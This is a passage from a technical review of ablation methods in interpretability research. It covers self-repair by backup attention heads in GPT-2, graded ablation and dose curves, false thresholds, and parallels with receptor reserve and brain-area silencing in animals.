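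They then checked whether the selected heads compensate. With the name movers ablated, they held the top eight heads at their intact outputs so these heads could not react. The margin fell by a further 0.90, against 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But holding eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, and none of those was a documented backup. This is further evidence that much of the repair happens outside the documented backups, which means the AUC measures agreement with an incomplete list.

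A complete circuit should respond to an ablation as the full model does. Gong and colleagues define incompleteness as the difference between how much margin the full model and the circuit each lose without the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. Ranking heads without the subtraction reduced it further, to 0.18, even though this ranking is much worse at finding the documented backups. A circuit can evidently match the model's overall response while containing the wrong heads.

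To separate these cases, they ablated each method's eight heads together with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average for conditional co-ablation, 1.71 for the ranking without subtraction and 1.24 for random heads. They call 0.99 a close match, but that is a large difference when the documented ablation lowers the margin by only 1.30 in total.

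Outside this one circuit, the evidence is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Tests in eight other models used induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In every model, ablating the ten heads that conditional co-ablation selected, along with the main induction heads, did more damage than ablating ten random ones. Averaged over model families, though, heads selected by a gradient-based score from the intact network did slightly more damage (6.9 times the random damage, against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation).

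### What single lesions missed in a game-playing network

Backup components make a single ablation look harmless, but interactions between components can make one look disastrous. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) showed this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play, and its weights were fixed throughout the experiments.

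They first disabled each neuron and each connection separately. Silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron also removes that connection.

The explanation lies in what neuron 0 does. It is the output for "no action". One of the inputs, neuron −4, excites it, and its connection to itself holds it down:

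| Lesion | Neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Its connection to itself | Becomes overactive and wins too often | Collapses |
| The connection from neuron −4 | Stays quiet | Unaffected |
| Both connections | Stays quiet | Recovers |
| The whole neuron | Silent | Unaffected |

The self-connection is necessary for playing the game only while neuron −4 is driving neuron 0. A researcher who cut only the self-connection would conclude that it was necessary and miss this condition. The second lesion removed the problem that the first had exposed; no other component took over a lost function. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect.

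To account for such combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each element's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each member's fair share of a group's earnings. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) had earlier described how to apply it to lesions, treating the intact elements as the group and the system's performance as the earnings. The method adds the elements to an empty network in random order, records how much performance changes when each one joins, and averages these changes over many orders. The values sum to the intact network's score.

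Neuron 0 came first in this ranking, and the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions missed the most important neuron, but that depends on what "important" means. The Shapley value averages over networks with all degrees of damage, most of which would never occur. The otherwise intact network plays just as well without neuron 0.

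The Shapley value is also a poor measure of necessity. It assigns ½ to both parts of an AND gate and to both parts of an OR gate, although only the AND gate's parts are individually necessary. The lesion results differ between the two gates, but averaging those results removes the difference.

### The cost of testing sets

A null result from ablating a single component shows that the network can do without it while the other components are intact and can adjust. The component may still have contributed before it was removed. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) gives the example of an orchestra, in which the other string players can cover for one who is missing, but losing the whole string section could badly affect the performance.

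Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A system of n components has 2ⁿ possible subsets:

| System | Components | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the game-playing network | 19 | 524,288 |
| Connections in the same network | 51 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Even for their tiny network, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, about 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions in total. Conditional co-ablation takes far less computation because it fixes one set of components in advance and varies only one other component at a time. But the researcher has to know the main components already, and may miss backups that only appear when several others have been removed.

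Self-repair interferes less with finding important components than with measuring their effects. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, point out that repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component still tends to have some measurable effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effect may not change which ones stand out. Ablation is therefore still useful for listing candidate components, but less reliable for showing that a component is irrelevant.

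Measuring the component's direct contribution is a first check for compensation that takes little compute. If the contribution is large but ablating the component has little effect, something is offsetting the loss. Researchers can then hold later components at their normal values to find which of them are responsible, and ablate those together with the original component to test whether the behaviour depends on the group. Each component added to the group also increases the general damage, so a joint ablation needs the same controls as a single one.

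## Ablating at several strengths

A full ablation can make a component look unimportant because other components compensate, or too important because the replacement value is strange. The hope behind graded ablation is that the shape of the response will reveal more than the endpoint does. As before, the ablation strength α mixes the component's normal value h with the replacement value h':

h(α) = (1 − α)h + αh'

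If h' is a constant, the mixture keeps all the information in h until α reaches 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5, 6 or 7, and the replacement value is 6. At α = 0.9 these become 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1. They are closer together but still distinct, so a later component that magnified the differences tenfold would undo the ablation. Partial ablation therefore tests whether the behaviour tolerates a weaker signal, and only full ablation tests whether it can do without the signal.

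A weaker ablation is also not always less disruptive. If a neuron's activation is normally close to 0 or close to 10, swapping one value for the other gives later layers a value they often received in training, but changing it only halfway gives them a 5, which they may never have received.

### Other ways to grade

Researchers can also grade the amount they remove and ablate each included part completely.

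| What increases | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Strength | Move the activation further towards the replacement value |
| Number of components | Ablate one head, then two, then three |
| Rank of the removed subspace | Project out one direction, then two, then three |
| Share of tokens | Ablate the component at more positions, or hide more tokens from it |

For all of these except strength, the curve depends on the order of removal. Removing the most important head first makes the behaviour decline early, while removing the same heads with that one last gives a curve that stays flat for a long stretch and then drops sharply. The horizontal axis also has no natural scale, since the step from one head to two may be much larger than the step from two to three.

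### The Hill curve

Pharmacologists often summarise a dose curve with the Hill equation. Applied to ablation, it is

effect(α) = E_max × αⁿ ÷ (α₅₀ⁿ + αⁿ)

E_max is the plateau that the effect approaches, α₅₀ is the ablation strength that produces half of E_max, and n sets the steepness of the curve. With E_max = 1, α₅₀ = 0.5 and n = 4, the effect rises slowly at first, which looks like a threshold. It is 0.06 at α = 0.25, 0.50 at α = 0.5, 0.84 at α = 0.75 and 0.94 at α = 1.

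A website of proposed standards for interpretability claims recommends plotting effect against ablation strength for neural networks. It suggests looking for a threshold, the half-effect strength, a plateau, and the strength at which other behaviours start to degrade. A plateau short of total failure might mean that something else produces the rest of the behaviour. A wide gap between the strength that impairs the target behaviour and the strength that impairs others might mean that the component is specific to the target behaviour. The site is not peer reviewed, and the numbers in its worked example are illustrative, so the proposal still needs testing.

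The Hill equation is hard to fit to ablation data because ablation strength stops at α = 1, while a drug's concentration can keep rising until the response levels off. If the half-effect strength α₅₀ is 0.5 and n is 2, the effect at α = 1 is only 80% of the maximum, E_max, so the ablation never reaches the fitted plateau. The problem is worse when the effect grows in a straight line with α. The equation can approach a straight line only if n is 1 and both E_max and α₅₀ grow without limit, so the fitted α₅₀ could be 50 or 5,000 even though half of the measured effect occurs at α = 0.5.

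### Redundancy gives a flat line

Suppose two components write a and b, each normally 1, and the network's output is min(1, a + b). Their sum is 2, but the output cannot exceed 1, so each component alone is enough. With zero as the replacement value, the outputs are:

| α | Grade a only | Grade a and b together | Grade a after removing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
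| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating *a* alone at several strengths gives a flat line, as it would if *a* did nothing. The intermediate strengths therefore don't show whether *a* is redundant or irrelevant. To find out, the researcher has to ablate *b* as well, which requires already suspecting that *b* can compensate for *a*.

Ablating both components gradually gives a real threshold: the output is unaffected up to α = 0.5, then falls linearly to zero. The threshold exists because the two components together supply twice what the output needs. If b is already missing, the threshold disappears and the curve for a is a straight line. The threshold is therefore a property of the pair in this state, and reporting it as a property of a would be a mistake.

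### False thresholds

A curve can also have a threshold when the mechanism has none. If the logit margin is 2 − 3α, it falls evenly from 2 to −1 as α rises from 0 to 1, but a score that counts only right and wrong answers stays perfect until α = 2/3 and then drops to zero. Over many inputs, accuracy falls at the strengths where individual answers flip. A steep accuracy curve may mean only that most inputs flip at about the same strength because they started with similar margins.

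Using probabilities causes a milder version of the same problem. If the margin between two possible words falls evenly from 4 to −4, softmax turns it into probabilities of 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02 at the five strengths in the table above. A Hill curve would fit these probabilities quite well, even though the margin falls in a straight line.

Normalisation can produce a false threshold even in the margin. Suppose one component supplies the whole residual stream. Scaling its output by 1 − α shortens the vector, and normalisation immediately restores the length. Later layers receive the same input at every strength below 1, and the effect appears only when the component is completely gone. In a less extreme case, the component writes a vector g times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. After normalisation to length 1, the amount of the stream that lies along the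 component's direction is

g ÷ √(1 + g²)

If g starts at 10, this amount starts at 0.995. Halving the component's output lowers it to 0.981, and removing three quarters lowers it to 0.928. It is 0.707 at α = 0.9 and falls to 0 at α = 1. The curve would look the same even if the network needed all of the component's relative strength, so the curve alone can't show that the network has a large reserve.

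### The slope at zero

The dose curve also connects ablation with gradient-based methods. Let m(α) be the behaviour measure at strength α. Its slope at α = 0 is the gradient of the measure with respect to the activation, multiplied by the planned change:

m'(0) = gradient · (h' − h)

Attribution patching uses this product to estimate the effect of replacing an activation without replacing it. The estimate assumes that the curve continues in a straight line. When a and b are graded together in the example above, the slope at zero is 0, so the method predicts no effect, but full ablation destroys the output.

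Adding up the slopes along the whole curve always gives the right total:

m(1) − m(0) = ∫₀¹ m'(α) dα

In the example, the slope is 0 over half the range and −2 over the other half, so the total is −1. Integrated gradients approximates this total from slopes at several strengths. A full ablation of the same part already gives the total, but one backward pass gives slopes for many components at once, so integrated gradients can save a great deal of computation.

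In GPT-2 small, slopes identified the backups of the name-mover heads better when compared before and after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues used attribution patching to score each head by its slope. On the intact network, these scores ranked the documented backups only modestly above other heads (an AUC of 0.650). With the name movers removed, the AUC rose to 0.767. Subtracting each head's first score from its second gave 0.911, close to the 0.941 from conditional co-ablation, which uses full ablations. Integrated gradients with five steps reached only 0.581 on the intact network, worse than a single slope, but the two scores also combined prompts differently, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

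### Putting every ablation on one scale

An α of 1 means the activation was fully replaced, whatever the replacement value. It does not measure how far the activation moved compared with the differences that matter for the task. The preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a scale that measures this relative distance.

They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact under test. For example, one statement might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and its partner in Rome. Let a be a neuron's activation on the current prompt and a' its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a')/2, and the contrast is Δ = a' − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then corresponds to the dose

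λ(v) = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, which favours neither prompt, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's activation. If the partner's activation is the replacement value, λ is simply 1 − 2α. Zero ablation can land almost anywhere:

| Normal activation | Partner's activation | Dose λ when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | −7 |
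| 1 | 4 | +1.67 |

In the first two rows, zero ablation moves the neuron the same distance, from 4 to 0. But the second pair differs by only 1, so there it moves the neuron four times as far as a swap with its partner would. In the last row, zero ablation moves the neuron away from its partner's value and exaggerates the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation has the same problem on individual pairs. If the average activation is 2.5, mean ablation is exactly neutral for the pair 4 and 1, but gives a dose of −2 for the pair 4 and 3. A researcher who applies either method to a whole dataset therefore averages over very different doses.

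### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model judged paired statements as true or false, and they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons with a large effect on the verdict. The table shows the verdict margin, summed over the two statements in a pair, before and after swapping the core neurons' activations between the two statements.

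| Model | Core neurons | Intact | Swapped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

They conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the effect. This estimate seems too high, because a swap both removes the neurons' support for the right verdict and adds support for the wrong one. If the margin falls linearly, setting the neurons to the neutral midpoint would remove only about 26 to 28% of it, which is still a remarkable amount for one or two neurons.

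The main experiment measured how later components respond. With the core held at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced one later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. This loss is the later component's contribution at that dose, and it is negative if the component was opposing the verdict. They propose that it follows a straight line:

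contribution = own part + γ × λ

The component is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. In the earlier self-repair example, component B was a counterweight. It added 1.5 minus 0.7 times whatever A wrote, and A normally wrote 2. Removing a fraction α of A's output makes B's output 0.1 + 1.4α, so B compensates gradually from the smallest ablation instead of switching on at some threshold.

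Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions (mostly single neurons and parts of attention heads) whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the intact models, many had little effect or opposed the correct verdict. The team fitted the line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and found 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The preprint describes these 68 directions as following the law, but the count includes every direction whose slope differs reliably from zero, and a line fitted to a curved relationship can also have a non-zero slope.

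The better evidence for a straight line comes from doses left out of the fit. At λ = ½ and −½, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. This is a fairly easy test because these doses lie between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also pass it. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off, so they claim the linear law only between −1 and 1. Both negative doses in the zero-ablation table fall outside that range, so the law doesn't cover them even though the scale does.

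They also checked whether the weights alone could predict γ. Directions that read from the residual stream along the line where the core neuron writes tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, which makes it less likely that the slopes are an artefact of the intervention. But the same alignment predicted about equally well how large a direction's contribution was in the intact model, so it may indicate general influence on the verdict more than this particular coupling.

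These results come from one task and one answer position, where the model writes "true" or "false". The 52 to 16 split also depends on choosing directions by their vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues then tested the law on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

### The name movers at partial strength

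Gong and colleagues ran a graded ablation on the same circuit. They scaled the outputs of all three name movers by 1 − α and measured the margin. They also measured the size of the backup heads' output relative to normal, and how much more margin the model lost on average when they ablated one backup as well.

| α | Margin | Change from previous row | Backups' output size | Further loss from ablating a backup |
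|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | – | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | −0.081 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | −0.061 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | −0.043 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.357 | −0.041 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The total drop is 0.226, compared with 0.284 in the main experiment. The intact margins also differ slightly (2.583 here and 2.574 in the main experiment), so the two experiments probably differed in their prompts or settings. The final margins are 0.067 apart, which is not alarming because it is less than the typical variation between sets of prompts in the main experiment (0.110). Still, the discrepancy makes the curve's exact height less reliable than its shape.

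The margin falls fastest at the start, with 36% of the total loss in the first quarter of the ablation. Extrapolating linearly from that step would predict a total loss of 0.324, which is over 40% too high. The rest of the network also compensates from the beginning. The name movers' direct contribution is about 2.52, so weakening them by a quarter would reduce the margin by about 0.63 if nothing else changed. The actual loss was 0.081, so the rest of the network offset about 87% of the expected loss. At full strength it offset 91%.

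The backups respond in nearly even steps. Each additional quarter of ablation strength increases their output size by 0.036 to 0.039 and the loss from ablating one of them by 0.014 or 0.015. Random heads barely change in size (1.006 at full strength).

When Gong and colleagues instead removed the name movers completely, one at a time, the curve bent upward. The backups' output size was 1.031 after one removal, 1.082 after two and 1.150 after three. Each increase was larger than the last, even though they removed the head with the largest individual effect first. Both experiments end in the same state, so the acceleration depends on how the researcher chose to grade the ablation, though it might look like a property of the backups.

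### Standing coupling or dormant backup

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that ablation recruits. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the coupling is already present in the intact network and ablation only releases it. If a backup switched on at some level of damage, its response should be flat up to that level and then rise. The table shows even steps instead, so Gong and colleagues' own data seem to favour Ahmad and colleagues' account.

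A straight line is also compatible with their account. In the model they used to prove that a backup can be undetectable, the support for the right answer is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the name movers' strength and b is the backup's activation. When b is 1, the total support stays at 1 as q falls from 1 to 0. Ablating the backup then reduces the support by 1 − q, which equals α. The backup is completely dormant in the intact network, but its importance grows linearly from the first small ablation of the name movers.

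The disagreement is therefore partly about words. In both accounts the weights already determine how the later head will respond, and a head can have a negative γ while doing the same job as a name mover. The graded data count against a common switch, where all the backups turn on at about the same ablation strength. They do not rule out separate switches, because if each head switched on at a different strength on each prompt, the average over eight heads and many prompts could still be close to a straight line. Plotting single heads on single prompts would help to settle this.

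### Flat curves in an image model

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (International Conference on Machine Learning), Wu and Summa (2026) used graded ablation to argue that a network does not need its attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention. Many researchers regard sinks as important in language models. Wu and Summa looked for them in Stable Diffusion 3, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt.

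Researchers multiplied the attention to a sink by a factor between 0 and 1 and scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The changes in score below are in thousandths of a point.

| Attention kept | Change in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.2 (−2.3 to +1.7) |
| 25% | −0.4 (−3.1 to +1.7) |
| 10% | +0.9 (−2.2 to +4.1) |
| 1% | +0.3 (−2.3 to +2.8) |
| 0% | −0.1 (−3.4 to +2.5) |

The curve is flat, and so is a second one for which Wu and Summa blended the sink's value vector towards an average. However, the sweep used only 32 prompts, and they had decided in advance that changes below 0.002 were negligible. Every interval in the table extends beyond that limit, so the sweep cannot exclude an effect they would have counted as meaningful. The target is also in some doubt. To show that the suppression worked, they report a 44,000-fold reduction in attention to the first token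 in the sequence, but that token is a true sink less than 0.2% of the time.

The full ablation was well powered and is better evidence here than the five imprecise points on the curve. Wu and Summa used 553 prompts and blocked the largest sink for each head in one layer, identifying the sinks again at each step. The score changed by −0.5 thousandths, with an interval of −1.7 to +0.7, which is inside their limit.

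They also varied the number of sinks blocked, from 1 to 50. The pictures matched the prompt about equally well throughout. A second score, from a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, fell 0.005 more when they blocked 10 sinks than when they blocked 10 random tokens, and 0.020 more at 50. Blocking just one sink was enough to change the picture, scoring 0.347 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.053 for a random token. The flat curve for prompt matching therefore shows only that the sinks are dispensable for that outcome, since they are necessary for producing that particular picture.

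### Removing more and more heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) varied how many attention heads they ablated in Llama3-70B. Each prompt contained two short sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the same rule, either ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues identified three types of heads, which they believe turn the tokens into abstract variables, predict the next variable and then retrieve the matching token.

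For each type, they ranked every head by how much patching it shifted the answer, then ablated the heads cumulatively from the top of the ranking. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-ranked head in the same layer in place of each head, and had to ablate almost all the heads to get the same result. They tested the ablations on 20 prompts not used for the ranking.

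This is good evidence that the ranking puts influential heads first. Yang and colleagues also call all three types necessary, which the experiment supports less well. A steep cumulative curve shows that removing the first several heads together is enough to break the behaviour, but not which of those heads the model could have lost without harm, or whether removing only a few would have sufficed. The control heads are also the ones least likely to matter for anything, so the comparison is easier to pass than one with random heads or with heads whose removal disturbs the residual stream equally. The experiment tested only one task, so the top-ranked heads might be ones that many tasks depend on. It also measured probability, which can fall to nearly zero well before the model has lost all its preference for the right answer.

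### A window between too little and too much

Work on steering, in which a researcher adds to an activation instead of removing it, gives some support to the hope that ablation can affect one behaviour at strengths too low to damage everything else. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, pushed the residual stream along the direction in which a single neuron writes. The size of this push, g, is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream. Because of normalisation, what later layers receive depends on g ÷ √(1 + g²), the same formula as in the example of a false threshold.

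One neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the model's output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Liu found that switches of this kind happen suddenly when the formula's value reaches about 0.3, or a g of about 0.31. If the push is too strong, the output becomes repetitive. For randomly chosen neurons in the same model, this happened at an average g of 1.37, or a formula value of about 0.81. Between these two levels, the model writes coherently in the other language.

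A researcher who tried only a g of 0.1 would see no effect, and one who tried only 2 would probably see gibberish and conclude that the neuron was merely fragile. The slope at zero would also have missed this neuron, which ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. Liu concedes that the rule is close to a definition, because coherent control means that the switch comes before the collapse. The substantive part is predicting where the two limits fall. Liu can predict the collapse from the weights and one ordinary run much better than the switch, which has to be measured.

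None of this shows that the neuron is necessary for choosing a language. Pushing a model into Chinese shows that the push is sufficient, but the model might choose its language just as well with the neuron ablated.

### What intermediate strengths can add

Whether a network can do without a component depends only on the effect of full ablation (α = 1). Two components whose full ablation has the same effect are equally necessary for that outcome, even if the effect grows linearly with α for one and jumps abruptly for the other. A behaviour could even fail at α = 0.5 and recover at α = 1, if the half-ablated activation is more unusual than the fully ablated one. The component would still be dispensable for that behaviour.

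Intermediate strengths can help show why a full ablation did harm. Suppose a component's activation normally lies between 4 and 10, and setting it to zero ruins the behaviour. If a mild ablation that keeps the activation above 4 causes most of the damage, the unfamiliar value of zero is unlikely to be the main cause. If the damage begins only below 4, the unfamiliar value might be the main cause. The check is not conclusive, because an activation within the normal range can still conflict with the rest of the input, but it takes only a few more runs.

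Intermediate strengths can also help show whether a component has a specific role. A researcher can measure a second behaviour at every strength and look for a range in which the behaviour under study fails while the second is unharmed. A full ablation might damage both and hide this difference. Both behaviours need continuous measures and comparable margins before failure, since otherwise the one with the smaller margin will appear to fail first.

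The most demanding use of graded ablation is to test a circuit hypothesis by its predictions. Such a hypothesis can specify how the margin and each later component should respond to an ablation of a given strength. Fitting the hypothesis on mild ablations and then predicting the effects of stronger ones is a harder test than interpolating between fitted points, because self-repair, saturation and normalisation can all change the shape of the response curve at strengths not yet measured.

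## Blockade in animals, and where the comparison with networks fails

The biological counterpart to ablation is blockade, which means stopping a receptor, a group of cells or a brain area from working, by drug, cooling, light or damage. In several experiments, brief and permanent blockade of the same brain area led to opposite conclusions, and the conflict was informative. A frozen network can't produce such a conflict, so only part of the method applies to networks.

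### Receptors, occupancy and reserve

A receptor is a protein that passes a signal into a cell when the right molecule binds to it. An agonist binds to the receptor and activates it. An antagonist binds without activating it, which keeps agonists out. If [L] is the concentration of an agonist and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors, the share of receptors filled is

occupancy = [L] ÷ ([L] + K)

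In Clark's early theory, summarised in *Adenosine Receptor Reserve and Long-Term Potentiation*, the response rises linearly with the fraction of receptors occupied, so a maximal response needs every receptor. Stephenson later allowed the relation to be nonlinear, which can describe cells that amplify a weak signal. In an example with strong amplification from *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors*, the response reaches 95% of its maximum when the agonist occupies only 15% of the receptors, and 99% when it occupies half. Receptors that aren't needed for a maximal response are called spare receptors, or the receptor reserve.

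To measure receptor reserve, pharmacologists permanently inactivate some of the receptors and test whether the agonist can still produce its maximal effect. The larger the reserve, the more receptors they must inactivate before the maximum falls (*Methodical Challenges and a Possible Resolution in the Assessment of Receptor Reserve*). They use permanent inactivation because a reversible antagonist only competes with the agonist, so enough agonist can overcome it.

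*A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* derives the response when only a fraction q of the receptors is left. For an agonist that activates every receptor it fills, the formula simplifies to

response = qγ[L] ÷ ((qγ + 1 − q)[L] + K)

Here γ is the amplification, and a γ of 100 closely reproduces the 15% and 50% example. The table applies the formula to a very strong dose and to a weak one, with [L] equal to K/100.

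| Receptors left | Strong dose, no amplification (γ = 1) | Strong dose, γ = 100 | Weak dose, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

When the signal is amplified, losing half the receptors cuts the response to a weak dose by a third but hardly affects the response to a strong one, even though the whole signal passes through the receptors. Ablation studies could easily have the same problem. A researcher who tests only inputs on which the network has a large margin may conclude that a component is unnecessary, even though the network would fail without it on harder inputs.

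*Quantification of signal amplification for receptors* also objects to the word "spare". In its example, the excess is 80 percentage points at 95% of the maximal response but 49 points at 99%. Two responses that depend on the same receptor can also have very different reserves. Reserve therefore depends on which response is measured and at what level, not on the receptors alone, just as a component's necessity depends on the chosen outcome.

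### Silencing a brain area

Neuroscientists often silence a brain area temporarily by injecting muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA and so quietens nearby neurons. They can also use optogenetics, which involves making neurons produce light-sensitive proteins so that light can control their activity. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* describes using light either to inhibit the targeted neurons directly or to excite inhibitory neurons, which then silence their neighbours.

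The strength of such a blockade is harder to define than the ablation strength α. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* reports that in mouse auditory cortex, light at 6.3 milliwatts suppressed activity over 1,500 micrometres and light at 9.5 milliwatts over 1,750. If the silenced region is roughly circular, the brighter light covers about a third more cortex. A larger behavioural effect at the higher power could come from silencing the same neurons more completely or from silencing additional ones.

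### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in two species that temporarily silencing a brain area did more harm than destroying it, although one would expect destruction to do at least as much.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice with a set interval between the presses, usually 700 milliseconds. Each rat solves this task with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier experiments had shown that rats without motor cortex still perform the learned sequence when tested five to ten days after the lesion. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. They estimated that the drug reached a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions had destroyed, but the rats produced far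 fewer correctly timed presses and their paw movements became disordered.

One rat did so badly at the usual concentration of 25 millimolar that the experimenters reduced it to 1 millimolar, but even this dose impaired the skill. They later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, and ten days afterwards it performed normally. This is the most convincing comparison in the rat experiments because the same animal received both treatments.

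In two rats, they also raised the volume from 100 nanolitres to 200 and 400. These rats made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. The harm therefore grew with the dose, but these results are far from enough to establish a dose curve, because they come from very few animals and the lowest concentration went to an unusually sensitive one.

The second species was the zebra finch, a songbird. A small brain area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, and their songs were close to normal when they resumed singing two days later. In another five birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of a young bird. The same dose had no effect when injected 300 to 500 micrometres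 above Nif, closer to HVC, so it is unlikely that the drug disrupted the songs by leaking into HVC.

### What happened downstream

Birds rarely sing for a day or two after brain surgery, so the lesion experiment had missed the period when the song might have been impaired. To observe that period, Otchy and colleagues implanted electrodes in 11 birds, destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current, and recorded from HVC throughout. In four birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

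In those four birds, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, the time taken to complete about 63% of the recovery. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in the recordings. Across birds, larger lesions disrupted HVC more, with correlations of −0.91 and −0.87 for two measures of its activity. This is also a graded result, with the amount of destroyed tissue as the dose.

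An area can need an input to work even when it doesn't need information from it. Suppose a neuron in HVC fires when its input reaches 10. It receives 8 from the neurons before it in the song sequence and 3 from Nif, which makes 11. Without Nif it receives only 8, so it stays silent and the sequence stops. If it then lowers its threshold to 7, an input of 8 is enough and the sequence runs again, because HVC's own connections still store the order of the song.

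Biologists call this kind of adjustment, which returns neurons to their usual level of activity, homeostatic regulation. Otchy and colleagues simulated it in a chain of 1,200 model neurons. Removing Nif's input slowed the activity travelling along the chain and often stopped it early. Letting the neurons adjust their excitability restored the activity. The real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered. This similarity supports the explanation, but Otchy and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms. In the rats, they didn't identify the affected downstream circuit.

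The animals also recovered without practising, so relearning can't easily explain the result. The birds with lesions on both sides did not sing until their songs had recovered, and the rats had no access to the task. The birds with one-sided lesions did sing during recovery, but their pattern of HVC activity improved mostly overnight.

Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information or computation from it. An area is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. They conclude that Nif and motor cortex are permissive for these learned skills, though both probably have instructive roles elsewhere. For example, rats need motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

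Researchers can test for a permissive role more directly in networks. In the simulation, Nif's input varied during a song but was the same in every song. Replacing it with its average across songs at each moment would have left the song intact, whereas replacing it with zero broke the song. Mean and optimal ablation make a similar substitution in a network, so researchers don't have to wait for the system to adjust.

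### Brief, lasting, then brief again

Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that an area was permissive, because the area might normally supply the information and another area might take over after the lesion. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by silencing the same area briefly, then persistently, then briefly again (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, preprint, 2025).

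| Stage | If the area is permissive | If the area is instructive but replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Brief silencing on some trials | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| Silencing throughout each session | Performance recovers as downstream areas adjust | Performance recovers as another area takes over |
| Brief silencing again | Little or no effect, because downstream areas no longer need the input | Performance falls again, because the animal has gone back to using the area |

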